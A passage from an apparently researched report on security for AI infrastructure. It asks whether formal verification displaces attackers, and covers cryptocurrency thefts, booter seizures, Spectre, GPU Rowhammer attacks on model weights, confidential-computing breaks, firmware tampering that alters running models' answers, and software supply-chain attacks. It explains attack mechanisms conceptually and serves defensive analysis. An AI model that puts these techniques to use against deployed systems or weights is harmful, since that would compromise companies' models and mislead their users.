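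Across all products, the number of zero-days stayed between 60 and 100 a year from 2021 to 2025, but the targets changed. Browsers, the main target in 2021 and 2022, made up less than 10% in 2025, while business software and network equipment made up a record 48%. Many of the flaws in these products were simple. Some, for example, let an attacker run a command on a device by hiding it in a web request, without corrupting memory. The shift looks like target displacement, and Charrier and colleagues think attackers are adapting to better browsers and phones. They also note that network equipment seldom runs the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder, which would make it attractive even if browsers and phones had not improved. Their figures include only the attacks that somebody detected.

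Attackers also moved to neighbouring components. A browser runs web pages inside a sandbox, which is meant to keep malicious code away from the rest of the device. The sandbox escapes that Charrier and colleagues analysed in 2025 all went through the operating system or software for particular graphics chips, and none used a general flaw in the sandbox itself.

### Cryptocurrency and the Bybit theft

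A smart contract is a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency according to fixed rules, on a shared ledger that no single company controls. Thieves can look for a flaw in the program, steal a private key (the secret number that authorises payments), or trick somebody who has one. Developers improved the contracts gradually, so this defence, unlike the switch to chip cards, has no starting date.

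In February 2025 thieves took $1.46 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Gerut (2026), in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*, calls it the largest financial theft ever reported. Bybit used an outside company's platform to manage the wallet that held the money, and the attackers got in through the laptop of one of that company's developers. They then tampered with the interface where Bybit's staff reviewed and approved payments. The staff signed what looked like a legitimate transaction, and the wallet's contract accepted their signatures and released the money.

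The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* says "the attackers never broke the smart contract" and traces the failure to the interface that the signers trusted. Within a month the thieves had converted 86% of the stolen ether into bitcoin, using private brokers, links between blockchains, and services that mix many people's coins together. The FBI quickly blamed North Korea (Fortune, 2025).

Even a complete proof of the contract would not have stopped the theft. A sensible specification would require the contract to pay when enough authorised people have signed, and they had signed. A proof that ruled out the theft would have had to connect what the signers saw on their screens with what the contract then did. Someone would also have had to make sure that the signers were using the version of the interface covered by the proof. AI companies face a similar problem when engineers approve code changes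 or access to model weights through a web page.

Yearly loss figures give a rough idea of whether thieves in general have moved from attacking code to attacking people. The totals come from three security firms that use different definitions. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* reports Chainalysis's totals, and Batycka's *$2.1b in crypto lost to hacks and exploits* gives TRM Labs' figures for early 2025. Unchained and The Defiant report Blockaid's count for 2026.

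| Period | Stolen | How thieves took it | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.38 billion | 44% from personal wallets, up from 7.3% in 2022 | Chainalysis |
| 2025 | $3.41 billion | Over 40% in the Bybit theft alone | Chainalysis |
| First half of 2025 | $2.1 billion in 75 incidents | Over 80% through stolen keys, recovery phrases and altered interfaces | TRM Labs |
| First half of 2026 | $1.07 billion in 212 incidents | 74% through keys, credentials and infrastructure | Blockaid |

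Several facts support the idea that attackers have moved away from exploiting code. Flash-loan attacks, which exploit contracts with money borrowed and repaid within one transaction, were a leading technique in 2020 but now cause less than 1% of losses. Chainalysis's *North Korean Hackers Steal $2bn in Record Crypto Theft Year* reports that losses at services that run on smart contracts stayed low in 2024 and 2025, even though the amount of money held there had recovered. Immunefi, which runs reward schemes for reporting flaws, also believes that attackers have moved towards keys and infrastructure, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026*.

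But thieves kept attacking contracts. The first half of 2026 had more incidents than any earlier half-year, and TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* shows that the increase came overwhelmingly from flaws in contract code. Many thieves exploited code for modest sums, while a few stole keys for far larger ones. The four largest incidents in Blockaid's count took $707 million, an average of $177 million, and operational failures led to the two largest. The other 208 took $358 million, an average of about $1.7 million.

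North Korea complicates any comparison between years. A group linked to it accounted for 55% of the losses Blockaid recorded in early 2026, so the averages depend heavily on what one government's hackers chose to do. Charrier and colleagues attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025, the year in which North Korea stole a record $2 billion. This would fit a switch from exploiting software flaws to targeting people, although the hackers may have hidden their zero-days better. Targeting people was not new, since the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* describes North Korean agents who had worked inside cryptocurrency projects under false names for years. Much of the loss through stolen keys probably came from risks that better code never covered, and nobody can say how much of it had shifted from software flaws.

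### Websites that sell attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people without technical skills, for as little as a few dollars a month. Customers include gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. Booters commonly send small requests to misconfigured servers that answer with large replies. They forge the return address on each request, so the replies go to the victim.

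Police have repeatedly seized booters' web addresses. In December 2018 an international operation seized 15, and attacks fell for a few weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that one seized booter was back among the world's million most popular websites three days after the seizure. Its owner had registered a spare address six months earlier.

The next big operation started on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in business. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the effect in four sets of records. Two came from decoy servers posing as misconfigured ones, the third from customers of the security company Netscout, and the fourth from the booters' own published totals. The paper's statistical model adjusts for the season and the general trend. It uses the logarithm of the weekly attack count, so a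 coefficient of −0.499 means that attacks fell to 61% of the expected number (e^−0.499).

| Records | Attacks per week before | After | Fall in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, attacks of the type booters favour | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

All four falls were statistically significant, but none lasted more than about six weeks. Vu and colleagues estimate the overall reduction at 20–40% and treat this as an upper limit, because attacks often decline around Christmas. A reduction of that size lasting six weeks would prevent, at most, as many attacks as normally happen in one to two and a half weeks.

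Just over half of the seized booters came back, typically within a day. They lost 80–90% of their visitors, yet the number of attacks recovered, so most of the demand must have gone elsewhere. About a quarter of the IP addresses that visited the seized sites tried more than one of them. In 2018 a large surviving booter took over much of the market. This time the two biggest, which already claimed over half of all attacks, stayed about the same size, and small new booters made up the difference. When police seized another 13 web addresses in May 2023, every booter returned, and none of the four sets of records shows a significant fall in attacks.

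A cheaper measure aimed at customers had a longer-lasting effect. From December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people that these attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while those on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

The booter seizures are a poor model for formal verification because they left the technical weakness in place. The misconfigured servers still answered forged requests, so anyone could open a new booter within hours. Criminologists would call this perpetrator displacement.

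### How much of the harm came back

The table compares the four cases by the share of prevented harm that reappeared by another route. None of the cases has a control group, which a proper displacement quotient requires.

| Case | Change in the blocked route | Change elsewhere | Share that reappeared | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British chip cards, 2016–2025 | Counterfeit losses down £32m a year | Remote-purchase losses down £9m a year | None visible after 2016, unknown before | Low |
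| Android, 2019–2024 | 187 fewer memory-safety flaws a year | About 45 more flaws of other types | About a quarter by number, less by severity | Moderate for flaws, low for attacks |
| Cryptocurrency, 2020–2026 | Some kinds of contract exploit nearly gone | Very large thefts through keys and staff | Unknown, and possibly large for North Korea | Very low |
| Booters, 2022–2023 | Attacks down 20–40% for up to six weeks | New and revived sellers | Nearly all of the lost activity, within six weeks | Fairly high |

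Of these defences, safer programming languages are the most like formal verification, because they remove flaws permanently and leave attackers to find something else. By that comparison, an AI company could expect a large net benefit. But the attackers most like those that AI companies worry about are the thieves in the cryptocurrency row, who had a government behind them, had time to wait, and wanted something they could reach through either code or people. The estimate in that row is the least certain.

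In the cryptocurrency thefts, Bybit lost about 850 times as much as the average victim among Blockaid's 208 smaller incidents. If better code had blocked 850 thefts of that average size, one theft as large as Bybit's would have cancelled the gain. Few of the gangs behind the small thefts could have carried out the large one, so h will rarely be anywhere near 850. A thief who steals model weights gets the same file by either route, so h is close to 1 and the benefit of better code depends mainly on d, the fraction of blocked attackers who get in another way.

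## Hardware, firmware and physical access

Every proof about software depends on the processor and memory working correctly, and attackers can target both directly. A few of these attacks require opening the server. Others work from an ordinary program that shares a chip with the victim's, and attacks on firmware often work over a network.

### How Spectre got past seL4's secrecy proof

A proof about machine code treats the computer as numbers in memory and in registers, the processor's small internal stores, with a rule for how each instruction changes those numbers. The rule for addition specifies the sum and where the processor puts it, but not how long the addition takes, how much power it uses or what it leaves in the cache.

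These omissions can matter even when the compiler is correct. Suppose a program overwrites a secret key with zeros when it no longer needs the key. Nothing reads the zeros, so a compiler may remove that step to save time. The program still produces the same results, as a proof about the compiler would guarantee, but the key stays in memory. Böhme cites research on several optimisations that preserve a program's behaviour but can still leak secrets.

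The seL4 team's proof about information flow has a similar gap. Suppose program B holds a secret that program A must not learn. Let s and t be two states of the machine that differ only in that secret, and write s ≈ t when A can read the same stored data in both. In simplified form, the theorem is

*if s ≈ t, then next(s) ≈ next(t)*

where next(s) is the state one step later. Applying it again and again shows that the data A can read never depends on the secret. But A can also measure time, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

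Spectre lets an attacker learn a secret by timing memory reads. It exploits speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it is known whether they are needed. Suppose the secret is 7. The processor speculatively reads it and fetches entry 7 of a table. That entry stays in the cache, so it loads faster than the others when the attacker times them all.

Spectre broke the secrecy that people wanted from a theorem the seL4 team had proved five years earlier. The theorem itself still holds, although Böhme writes that Spectre violates the property the team proved.

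The seL4 researchers call their remedy time protection. Before the kernel hands a processor core from one program to another, it clears that core's caches and its records of past guesses. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the time spent clearing reveals nothing. Each program also gets its own part of the larger cache that the cores share. Time protection can restore much of the lost isolation, but only if chip designers provide a way to clear everything that matters. The x86 and Arm processors that the researchers tested had no way to do this, but a RISC-V research chip with an extra instruction for the purpose did.

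### Proofs that include side channels

A leakage contract lists what an attacker might observe at each step of a program. It lets researchers include side channels in a proof without modelling the whole chip, which would be almost impossible because manufacturers keep many details secret. In one common contract, the attacker sees which instruction runs and which memory addresses it uses, but not the data. A program that runs extra instructions whenever a bit of a key is 1 fails under this contract, because the sequence of instructions depends on the key. In a stronger contract, the attacker also sees the addresses used during speculative execution, which covers Spectre.

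*Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* (Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati, 2025) applies this method to the desktop version of WhatsApp. It derives a formal model from the app's machine code and proves that an attacker who breaks into a session can't read messages from before the break-in. It then adds side channels to the analysis of how WhatsApp starts a conversation, and finds a new leak. WhatsApp behaves differently for new and existing contacts, so a malicious app on the same device could tell them apart and work out whom the user talks to. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, confirmed the problem.

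Such a proof covers only the leaks that the contract describes. If a chip leaks something else, such as its power use, a program that passed the analysis can still reveal secrets. Nasrabadi and colleagues also had to leave memory operations out of their main WhatsApp model to keep its size manageable. Their tool analyses code for Arm and RISC-V processors, not for the GPUs that do most of the computing in an AI data centre.

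### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

Programs rely on memory to return what they stored there. Memory chips hold bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and reading one row many times rapidly can drain charge from the rows beside it. If enough charge leaks before the chip refreshes those rows, a 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. Researchers discovered this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory more than ten years ago.

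In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker's program needed only ordinary user rights, but it had to share the card with the victim's program, and the card's error correction had to be off. They flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they attacked.

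A single flip was enough to ruin a model. The test models stored each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign, a five-bit exponent e and a ten-bit fraction f:

*weight = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)*

Changing the top bit of e from 0 to 1 adds 16 to e, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The team tried this on five image-recognition models, and the accuracy of one, ResNet50, fell from 80% to below 0.1%. Flipping bits in the fraction had almost no effect. The attacker couldn't choose which weight would land on the weak cell, but eight attempts were typically enough to hit one that mattered.

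NVIDIA recommends turning on error correction, which stores 8 check bits for every 128 bits of data so that the card can repair any single flipped bit among them and detect any two. GPUHammer found that this slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% and used about 6% of the memory, which is a reasonable overhead for stopping the attack.

It did not stop the next attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which reads the rows next to the target far more often between refreshes. The table compares its results with those of two earlier attacks on the same type of card, including *GPUBreach* (2026).

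| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte, error correction off | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruin a model's accuracy |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Take control of the whole computer |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crash the card or take control of the computer, even with error correction on |

With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 128 bits. Two flips make the card stop every program running on it, and the team could cause this about once an hour. Three flips can trigger the same correction as a single flip elsewhere, so the error-correction circuit changes a fourth bit and outputs wrong data. The team used both kinds of error to alter the table that controls which memory a program may use, which let it take over the computer. The attack took four days to prepare and under two minutes to carry out.

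This matters for proofs of isolation. In the HACMS test, the red team controlled one partition of a helicopter's computer and couldn't break out of it. On a server with one of these cards, an attacker in a similar position might be able to change the memory tables that a verified driver had set up correctly.

The largest models are probably safer than this suggests, because they run on server GPUs with a different kind of memory, HBM. GPUHammer caused no flips on an A100, which uses HBM, and GPUThor caused none on the HBM cards or newer workstation cards it was tested on. But *GPUBreach* points out that NVIDIA's security notice lists several generations of GPU as possibly affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, which are now common in AI data centres. An AI company that doesn't share its GPUs with strangers is much less exposed, since an attacker would first need to get a program onto them.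 A proof about the software wouldn't prevent the flips, but memory makers could do more by counting how often each row is read and refreshing its neighbours before their bits flip. Lin and colleagues expect this to work.

### Attacks on confidential computing

Normally, whoever controls a server's hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine on it. Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the processor, so the hypervisor and the server's administrators can access only encrypted data. The processor also provides attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. An AI company can check the signature before sending its model weights to a rented server.

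Attestation also connects a proof to a particular machine. A company may have a proof about a hypervisor, but it needs evidence that the server it is using, perhaps in another country, is running that hypervisor and not a modified copy. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts to rank AI security priorities by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth, and formal verification came ninth.

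In 2025 researchers published three attacks on this technology, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker puts a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot to observe or redirect the encrypted data. To save time, server processors always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, so an attacker can recognise repeated values, or put an old value back, without knowing the encryption key. WireTap and TEE.fail used such patterns to recover keys that sign attestations. With one of those keys, an attacker could make a fake server look genuine, and a company might send it the weights.

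TEE.fail worked against the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. The attack takes about three minutes and requires control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's protection has to be combined with Intel's or AMD's protection for the main processor, so a failure there can undermine the GPU as well. This dependence is part of the reason NVIDIA's protection was vulnerable. The researchers estimate that the equipment costs about $50 for Battering RAM and under $1,000 for each of the other two attacks.

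Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside what these products are designed to stop. That choice is defensible, because protecting memory against tampering would make it slower. But it fits badly with how companies use the products. The design treats the server's administrators as untrusted, and some administrators can walk up to the machine. A verified operating system wouldn't help much against them either, because they can install a different one without finding a flaw in it.

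An attacker with physical access can also tamper with a chip's power supply. *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) describes how briefly disturbing the power to this card, a deliberately weakened relative of the A100, unlocked memory that NVIDIA had disabled. The aim was to get a better card, but a glitch at the right moment can also make a processor skip a security check.

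### The small computer inside the server

The baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart and reconfigure a server remotely, is a computer with its own operating system and network address. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reports flaws that could give attackers control below the server's main operating system. todb's *Lights Out* (2026), a September post for the security company runZero, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, a widely used open-source version of the controller's software. Some of these flaws let an attacker get in without a valid login.

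NVIDIA's AI servers also depend on these controllers. NVIDIA's security researchers examined a controller firmware package common in modern data centres. They had no source code, so they reverse-engineered the compiled firmware and found 18 vulnerabilities, from careless password handling to memory corruption.

On 29 October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published a demonstration of what an attacker could do from this position. Its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA. The researchers changed a model's weights after the server had loaded them into memory. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack worked remotely and took less than a minute.

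Companies often check a model file's signature before loading it, but that check can't detect later changes. The Eclypsium report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls this an "integrity gap" between the file a company verified and the model actually running. An attacker might prefer a subtler change than a bad medical answer. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, gives the report's example of a coding model that starts recommending weaker security checks, and users would have little reason to suspect the hardware.

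The demonstration began with an attacker who already had privileged access, so it is better evidence of how much damage a break-in could do than of how likely one is. Eclypsium sells firmware security and so has a commercial interest in the findings, but two independent hardware experts reportedly endorsed them. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong controls on memory access block them.

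Formal verification could address much of this risk. Geller reports that the easiest target was the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. These are software, and so is the controller's firmware. A proof of memory safety would rule out the memory-corruption flaws that NVIDIA's team found, and a proof that every command requires a valid login would rule out the login flaws. But firmware usually comes from a supplier who may not share the source code or be interested in proofs. If the firmware stays unverified, attackers blocked by a verified operating system could target the controller instead, using much the same skills.

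### Tampering with chips before delivery

An attacker could also alter a chip during design, manufacture or shipping. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spying chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and nobody has publicly shown one of the chips. There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI accelerator whose circuits were maliciously altered during manufacture.

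Tampering during shipping is better documented. An internal US National Security Agency document, published in 2014, describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, installing implants and sending it on. Counterfeit chips are another known problem, and *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists them among the risks to AI hardware. Most counterfeiters presumably want money, but a company that fails to detect a fake chip could also miss a sabotaged one.

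The lack of confirmed cases of chip tampering is only weak evidence that chips are safe, because it is so hard to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how rival countries could check each other's AI data centres when neither trusts the other's chips. Its unsolved problems include how to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the original design.

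A spy who alters chips at the factory has to plan years ahead, often without knowing which company will receive them. The change has to survive testing and still be useful when the chip is deployed. Bribing an engineer or tampering with a shipment addressed to the target would usually be easier.

### Proofs about hardware

Chip designs can also be formally verified, because engineers write them in languages much like programming languages. Chipmakers have long proved properties of important parts, such as arithmetic units. A proof about the design applies to the physical chip only if the chip matches the design, so the chip-scanning problem that Baker and colleagues describe is the hardware equivalent of checking a compiler's output.

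In 2023, researchers in Bochum, Germany, made some progress on checking whether a manufactured chip matches its design. They compared electron-microscope images of four chips with design files that they had changed in 40 places, and found 37 of the changes. But the process destroys the chip, so a company can test only a sample and must trust that the chips it installs match the sample.

Proofs about hardware also depend on assumptions. Böhme describes two small processors for embedded devices, both designed to protect secret code from the rest of the system and proved by their designers to do so. Other researchers then found seven things an attacker could do that the proofs didn't cover. They also found nine assumptions that could fail in practice, and showed how to exploit each one. One was that all parts of the system used keys of the same length. An AI accelerator has far more circuits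 than either processor.

For the most valuable components, a separate device may be more practical than a fully verified accelerator. Baker and colleagues suggest small, well-tested hardware that sits outside the AI chips and inspects the data passing between them. Such a device could also enforce the limit on outgoing data that Gekker and colleagues propose, even if the accelerators had been compromised, as long as every connection out of the building passed through it.

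### Which attackers can use each route

These attacks differ greatly in the access they require, which largely determines who can use them.

| Route | Access required | Most likely attackers | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side channels such as Spectre | A program on the same processor | Skilled criminals and states, mainly in shared clouds | Time protection, leakage contracts, separate machines |
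| Bit flips in GPU memory | A program on a vulnerable GPU | Skilled criminals and states | Better memory, no sharing of GPUs |
| Management controllers | A connection to the controller's network | Almost any hacker once a flaw is public | Verified firmware, an isolated network |
| Memory interposers | A few minutes at the server and control of its operating system | States, and staff who work for them | Physical security, stronger memory encryption |
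| Chip tampering | The design, the factory or the shipment | A few states | Inspection, several suppliers |

Physical attacks scale poorly. To sabotage 10,000 servers with a three-minute attack on each, an intruder would need 500 hours inside the building. This rules out most ordinary crime, but it protects much less against theft of model weights, because one group of servers may hold a complete copy and the thief has to succeed only once.

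Most of the hardware risk existed before anyone verified the software, so it is residual rather than displaced. Attackers who lose a software route are most likely to move to management controllers, which they can reach remotely and exploit with ordinary hacking skills. Few criminals will switch to attacks that require someone to take a circuit board into a data centre. An intelligence service might, but it may already have been preparing to do so.

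AI has probably changed the balance most for firmware. Claude found hundreds of bugs in well-tested open-source libraries, and firmware has had far less testing. Reconstructing how a program works from its compiled code, as NVIDIA's researchers did, is slow work for people, and AI agents could do much of it. Finding flaws in memory chips and processors, however, takes experiments on real equipment. In GPUThor, searching one section of one card's memory with one pattern of data took about a day with error correction on. An AI system could suggest better patterns or run many cards at once, but each test would still take time. Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor credits AI with its discoveries, so the evidence so far that AI has made attacks on the hardware itself easier is weak.

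## Software and model supply chains

A proof covers one program, and an AI company writes only a small part of the software it runs. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* measured 48 open-source projects of the kind companies use to build and serve models. They depend, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 packages, and the whole stack has about 392 million lines of code. Even if all 123 libraries that Anthropic and Theorem worked on were among those packages, they would make up only about 1% of them.

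An attacker needs to compromise only one package. Suppose each package independently has one chance in 10,000 of carrying malicious code in a given year (a made-up figure). The chance that at least one of 11,508 packages does is 1 − 0.9999^11,508, or about 68%. A malicious package usually runs with the same rights as the program that uses it, so it can steal that program's passwords even if every other package is flawless.

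### From the author to the cluster

A programmer writes a change and stores it in a source repository, often on GitHub. A build system compiles the source into a binary, the machine code that computers run, and packages it for distribution. A registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, offers the package for download, and an update tool installs it on the AI company's machines.

| Step | What an attacker could change | Would a proof expose it? |
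|---|---|---|
| Author | Write a hidden flaw into the code | Yes, if the flaw breaks the proven property |
| Source repository | Add code through a stolen account, or weaken the specification | Yes for the code, if somebody reruns the proof; no for the specification |
| Build system | Insert code during compilation | Only if the proof is about the finished binary |
| Package registry | Upload a different package under the same name | Only if users check that they have the binary the proof is about |
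| Update channel | Send one customer a tampered or outdated version | Only with the same check |
| AI cluster | Replace the program after installation | No, though attestation might |

A company can rely on a proof about source code only if the source meets the specification, the binary faithfully translates that source, and the cluster runs that binary. The proof establishes only the first condition. A proof about the binary itself, like those for the 123 libraries, makes the second unnecessary. No proof about a program can establish the third, which depends on what somebody installed. To check it, the company has to compare the installed file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, with the hash of the file the proof covers.

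### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project the first of many fixes, according to CyberScoop. Two other personas then began complaining to Lasse Collin, who ran the project, about the lack of updates, apparently to get Jia Tan accepted as a maintainer. Jia Tan did become co-maintainer and could then add code without anyone's approval, The Intercept (2024) reports.

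Early in 2024 Jia Tan released two versions of xz with a backdoor. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explained that most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it was only in the release archives, which Linux distributions download to build their own packages. Collin, known online as Larhzu, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed those archives and that the activating code was never in the repository (Larhzu, 2024).

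The script added the backdoor only when building a Debian or RPM package for x86 Linux with the GCC compiler. Once installed, the backdoor acted only inside the SSH server, the program through which administrators log in to a machine remotely. It substituted the attacker's code for a function that the server calls during logins. Freund noticed that failed logins were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and looked for the cause. By then, few distributions had adopted the new versions outside pre-release editions.

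A proof about the source in the repository would have remained valid, because the compression code there was fine. A no-crash proof like those for the 123 libraries would probably have missed the backdoor too. It would have covered a RISC-V binary, which never received the backdoor, and the test program would not have been an SSH server. Jia Tan had also prepared for the public tests by getting OSS-Fuzz to agree in 2023 to build the library without a feature that the backdoor later relied on.

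A stronger proof could have exposed the backdoor. Nobody could have proved that the distributed x86 library doesn't modify other programs' data, because the backdoor overwrote an address belonging to the SSH server. But Zellic's x86 work doesn't yet cover programs that load their libraries from separate files, as the SSH server does.

A simpler check was to compare the release archive with the repository. Some developers want to force future attackers to put everything in the repository, where anyone can read it. Adrian, in *New supply-chain security tool*, doubted that this would be enough. He posted the tampered build file and asked whether readers could find the malicious part without looking up the answer. A proof about the finished binary wouldn't depend on anyone spotting the malicious part.

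### TanStack's valid provenance records

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. Its releases carry provenance records, which are attestations of the repository and build process that produced each package. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, all with valid records. TanStack's *Postmortem* describes the attack:

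1. The attacker proposed a change to the code. An automated job that measures how much a change would enlarge the libraries built it without waiting for approval, and so ran the attacker's program.
2. That program put tampered files into a cache that the project's jobs shared, under the name that the release job would look for. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it.
3. Nearly eight hours later a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release job. The job loaded the tampered files from the cache and ran them.
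4. The malware searched the job's memory for the temporary token that authorises publishing, and used it to upload packages straight to npm.

The job's real publishing step never ran because the malware had broken the project's tests. TanStack considers this lucky, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours. An outside researcher reported the attack after about 20 minutes.

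The malware in the @tanstack packages ran during installation, before anyone called a function in the libraries. It collected passwords and keys, then found and infected other packages the victim maintained. It also made part of the installation fail so that npm would discard the traces, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026).

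The provenance records correctly identified TanStack's repository and its usual release job as the source of the packages. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for such records, corrects press reports that the packages met its Level 3. npm's records meet Level 2, which shows where a package was built. Level 3 also requires the build system to keep builds from interfering with one another, and SLSA argues that a system meeting it would have stopped the attack. Later attackers have exploited the same weakness. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in August 2026 somebody published ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid records. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes a further case in September.

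The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that identify genuine OpenAI apps, so the company replaced the certificates, and Mac users had to update their apps. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reached its user data or intellectual property. Damage elsewhere took longer to appear. In September, The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reported that somebody had used a stolen token to copy about 170 private repositories belonging to the security company CrowdSec.

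A proof about the build system might have helped TanStack, but proofs about its libraries would not have. SLSA Level 3 requires that no build can put false entries into a cache that another build uses. This requirement is already close to a formal specification and resembles the isolation that the seL4 team proved for programs sharing a processor. The proof would have to cover each project's settings as well as the build system's code, because TanStack's own settings let code proposed by a stranger run in the wrong place. According to SLSA, GitHub's current method of reaching Level 3 also moves trust from each project's developers to whoever controls a shared build recipe.

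### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library and gateway that lets programs send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI without changing the source code on GitHub. PyPI removed the versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers seem to have bypassed the project's build system, perhaps by using a maintainer's PyPI account.

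The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and the tokens that control Kubernetes clusters, then sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the second version was enough to expose a user, even if no program used the library. Customers who ran the official container image were safe because it specifies the exact version of each package.

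A proof about LiteLLM's source code would have stayed true throughout the attack, even though the uploaded packages differed from that source. Comparing the two would have exposed the difference immediately, and the maintainers have since made this comparison for every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6.

The maintainers think the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their build system and had been compromised. Build systems often give such tools access to source code and credentials. A proof checker that runs in the same place could be just as useful to an attacker, so it should run without publishing credentials.

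### Thompson's compiler

In a 1984 lecture Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how to hide a backdoor that appears in no source code. Compilers are programs too, and programmers usually compile each new version with the previous one. Thompson's attack goes like this:

1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both changes.
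3. Compile this source once, then delete both changes from it.

A compromised compiler binary can insert a backdoor into every later version of the compiler that it builds, even though anyone who reads the source finds nothing wrong. An attacker could use the same method to make a proof checker accept one particular false theorem.

One defense against a compiler that adds a backdoor is to prove properties of the binary. If the specification says that a login program admits only people with a valid password, a secret password would violate it, whichever compiler added it. But a proof that the program never crashes would not rule out a secret password, because accepting one doesn't cause a crash.

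Reproducible builds are another reply. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Outsiders can then rebuild a package and compare the result with the published version. This would have exposed the TanStack and LiteLLM packages, because nobody could have produced them from the public source. If three outsiders each had an independent 10% chance of using a compromised build system, the chance that all three did would be 0.1%. But the risks aren't always independent. Everyone who rebuilt XZ from the tampered archive in the same way would have got the same backdoor. A compromised compiler could likewise insert the same backdoor for everyone who used it.

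David Wheeler developed a test for the compiler problem. Let s be the compiler's source and A the suspect binary, which supposedly came from compiling s with itself. Wheeler's method uses an unrelated compiler, T:

*B = s compiled with T*

*C = s compiled with B*

A and B contain different machine code because T translates source code differently. But if both are faithful to s, they behave alike, so C should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T doesn't, C and A will differ. To pass the test, an attacker would have to plant a matching backdoor in both A and T. The compiler must also be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input.

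Independent proof checkers work on the same principle. Different people write small checkers in different programming languages, build them with different compilers and run them all on the same proof. The results are easier to compare than the output of compilers, because each checker only accepts or rejects the proof. Using several checkers matters more when proofs come from strangers, because an attacker could design a proof to exploit an obscure checker bug that honest users may never trigger.

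### Model files, weights and training data

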